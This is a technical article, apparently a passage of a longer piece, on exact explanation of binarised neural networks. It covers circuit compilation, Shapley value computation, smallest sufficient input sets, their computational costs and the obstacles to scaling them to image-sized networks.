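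The circuit shows which pixels the network never uses and which ones can push the decision in only one direction. Some unused pixels lay near the middle of the image, and Shi and colleagues traced them to a filter output that had no effect on the final answer.

The size of a circuit is hard to predict from the network's architecture. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points to tell ones from twos, reached 98.18% and 96.93% accuracy, but one circuit had 1,298 nodes and the other had 203.

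### Shapley values from a circuit

Exact Shapley values need the average output for every group of fixed features. A suitable circuit makes these averages easy to calculate. Take an example neuron from Shi and colleagues, which outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

and 0 otherwise. If C is off, it needs A or B. If C is on, it needs both. As a circuit, this is

(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)

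The two halves of the formula can never both be true, so their probabilities add. Within each half, the parts joined by "and" share no inputs, so their probabilities multiply. If every input is on half the time, the average output is ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½. Keeping A on raises it to ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Doing this separately for every group would still take 2ᵈ calculations. But the Shapley weight of a group depends only on its size, so each gate in the circuit can store one total for each group size. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) applies this approach to circuits with the two properties above, and notes that compiling a BNN into such a circuit can take a lot of computation.

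When A and B are on and C is off, each of the three inputs gets an attribution of exactly 1/6. Their weights differ in size, but over binary inputs the neuron fires whenever at least two of three conditions hold: A is on, B is on and C is off. An attribution based on the weights would show differences that have no effect on the output.

*Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) applied the circuit method to a BNN that classifies blocks of Californian housing as high or low in value. The network had 13 binary inputs, 13 hidden neurons and one output. Converting it to a logical formula took 1.3 hours, and converting the formula to a circuit took less than a second. Computing all the Shapley values for 100 inputs from the circuit then took 4.2 minutes. Applying the Shapley formula to the network's outputs took 7.7 hours and gave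 the same values.

The comparison overstates the benefit of compilation at this size. Thirteen binary inputs have only 8,192 combinations, while the circuit had 18,671 nodes, so the circuit was larger than the complete table of outputs. A program can use that table to calculate every v(S) for one input by fixing or averaging each feature in turn. This takes roughly 100,000 simple operations, or well under a second on an ordinary computer. Compilation becomes useful when the table is too large to compute and the circuit is small, as for the 256-pixel digit network.

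Recent theory explains why this is difficult to extend. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that exact Shapley values are computationally hard for BNNs with just one hidden layer. For a fixed width, however, the time grows only polynomially with depth and the number of inputs. Their conversion takes time proportional to

Rᵂ × a polynomial in the other dimensions

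where W is the width and R is the number of inputs that a neuron needs to switch on. With R = 10, widening the network from 10 to 20 neurons multiplies the first factor by ten billion. Narrow, sparse networks are therefore the best candidates. *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (2022) takes that route by training small, sparse networks for which Shapley values are tractable, and extends the values to hidden neurons and connections.

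### Smallest sufficient sets

A sufficient set is a group of inputs whose values guarantee the network's output, whatever values the other inputs take. For the sign neuron with binary inputs at (1, 1), x₁ alone is sufficient. An attribution map gives each input a score but doesn't provide this guarantee.

The usual method starts with every input fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a logic solver searches for values of the freed inputs that would change the answer. If it finds any, the last input goes back into the set. The result has no unnecessary members, but it may not be the smallest possible set. For

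sign(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5)

at (1, 1, 1), freeing x₁ first leaves the set {x₂, x₃}, while freeing x₂ first leaves {x₁}.

Finding a smallest set requires a different search. The solver keeps a list of groups of inputs that can change the output when they change together. A sufficient set must contain at least one member of each group. In the example, changing x₁ and x₂ flips the output, so the solver might try {x₂}. That fails because changing x₁ and x₃ also flips the output. {x₁} is the smallest set with a member of each group, and it passes the test.

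In the digit network, Shi and colleagues found an image of a zero in which three white pixels were sufficient for the classification. They set the other 253 pixels so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. The explanation was exactly right about the network, and it showed how little of the image the decision depended on.

Explanations of larger networks can be unwieldy. Kar and colleagues explained spiking networks that classify digits using sets of pixels with no unnecessary members, though not necessarily the smallest such sets. For networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons that distinguish three digits, the sets contained 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels on average. For networks with 32 to 128 hidden neurons that distinguish all ten digits, the averages were 280 to 437 pixels.

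Running time depended heavily on how Kar and colleagues encoded the problem. For the three-digit networks, a purely logical formula took 6 to 11 hours per explanation, while one that included integer arithmetic took 3 to 8 minutes. A purely logical formula may have to list combinations of inputs, and there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 inputs from 40. Arithmetic replaces the list with a single sum. Kar and colleagues call their method scalable because its running time is linear in the number of inputs, but this is true only of the number of solver calls. Each call can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

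*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a solver that accepts conditions such as "at least two of these three" directly and produces proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be useful for sufficient sets, because their guarantee depends on the solver's finding that no counterexample exists.

Unrealistic inputs are a problem here as well, because a solver normally considers every combination of values, including a husband who has never married. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted if-then rules from the training data and excluded inputs that broke them. For BNNs trained on census records, the average size of the smallest sufficient set of features fell from 7.51 to 3.00. The average size of the smallest set that could change the answer rose from 1.40 to 2.15, because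 some of the single-feature changes had produced impossible combinations. The rules were over 99% accurate on test data, but the explanations are no longer guaranteed to hold for inputs that break them.

Tracing the calculation can add detail about the hidden neurons. *From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) translates a BNN into a Petri net, a model in which each step of a calculation is a separate event. In its example, a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, changing one input alters the sums in both hidden neurons but flips the output of only one, and that flip changes the prediction. In a network this small, comparing the neurons' outputs before and after the change would identify the same neuron. Many neurons could flip at once in a larger network, and the paper leaves scaling to future work.

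### What blocks image-scale networks

The largest BNNs that Zhang and colleagues analysed had 200 hidden neurons and took 784 black-and-white pixels as input, whereas the first layer of a standard ResNet-18 produces about 800,000 values for one photograph. They kept the analysis manageable by restricting it to a chosen region, such as all images that differ from a given one in at most a few pixels. Allowing up to four changed pixels covers about 15.7 billion of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible images. A sufficient set found this way holds only within the chosen region.

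Real-valued inputs make even single neurons harder to compile. Shi and colleagues give an upper limit on the size of the diagram for a neuron with integer weights. The limit is proportional to the number of binary inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. A 3 × 3 filter over three channels of black-and-white pixels has 27 inputs with weights of ±1, so the limit is about 27 × 27 = 729, ignoring the threshold. An 8-bit pixel needs eight binary inputs, with weights of magnitudes from 1 to 128. The filter then has 216 inputs with weights whose magnitudes total 6,885, and the limit is about 1.5 million. The actual diagram may be much smaller, but the network contains thousands of such neurons.

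Full-precision weights in the first and last layers cause similar trouble. When Shi and colleagues tried to compile ten single neurons, each with 256 binary inputs, every compilation ran out of memory at five digits of precision. Two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy, so rounding the weights could help, but the explanation would then describe the rounded network. Real-valued shortcuts are also an obstacle because later layers then receive values other than ±1. Batch normalisation is easier to handle because it becomes part of the threshold if a sign step follows.

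Faster compilers may ease these limits. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) reports a significant improvement in compilation time, but for Bayesian network classifiers rather than binarised neural networks.

Faster computation would not by itself make these Shapley values meaningful for photographs. Bertossi and León weight all binary inputs equally when averaging, which they acknowledge ignores dependencies between features. For images, almost all such inputs look like random static, so the values would mainly describe how the network responds to static.

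A coarser exact calculation is already practical for a mixed-precision network. Dividing an image into a 4 × 4 grid gives 16 patches, which can be kept or removed in 65,536 combinations. A device that classifies 1,000 images a second could run them all in about 66 seconds. The results would give exact Shapley values for the patches, given the chosen method of replacing removed patches. They would also identify the smallest group of patches that preserves the predicted class no matter which others are removed. At the same rate, a 6 × 6 grid would take more than two years.
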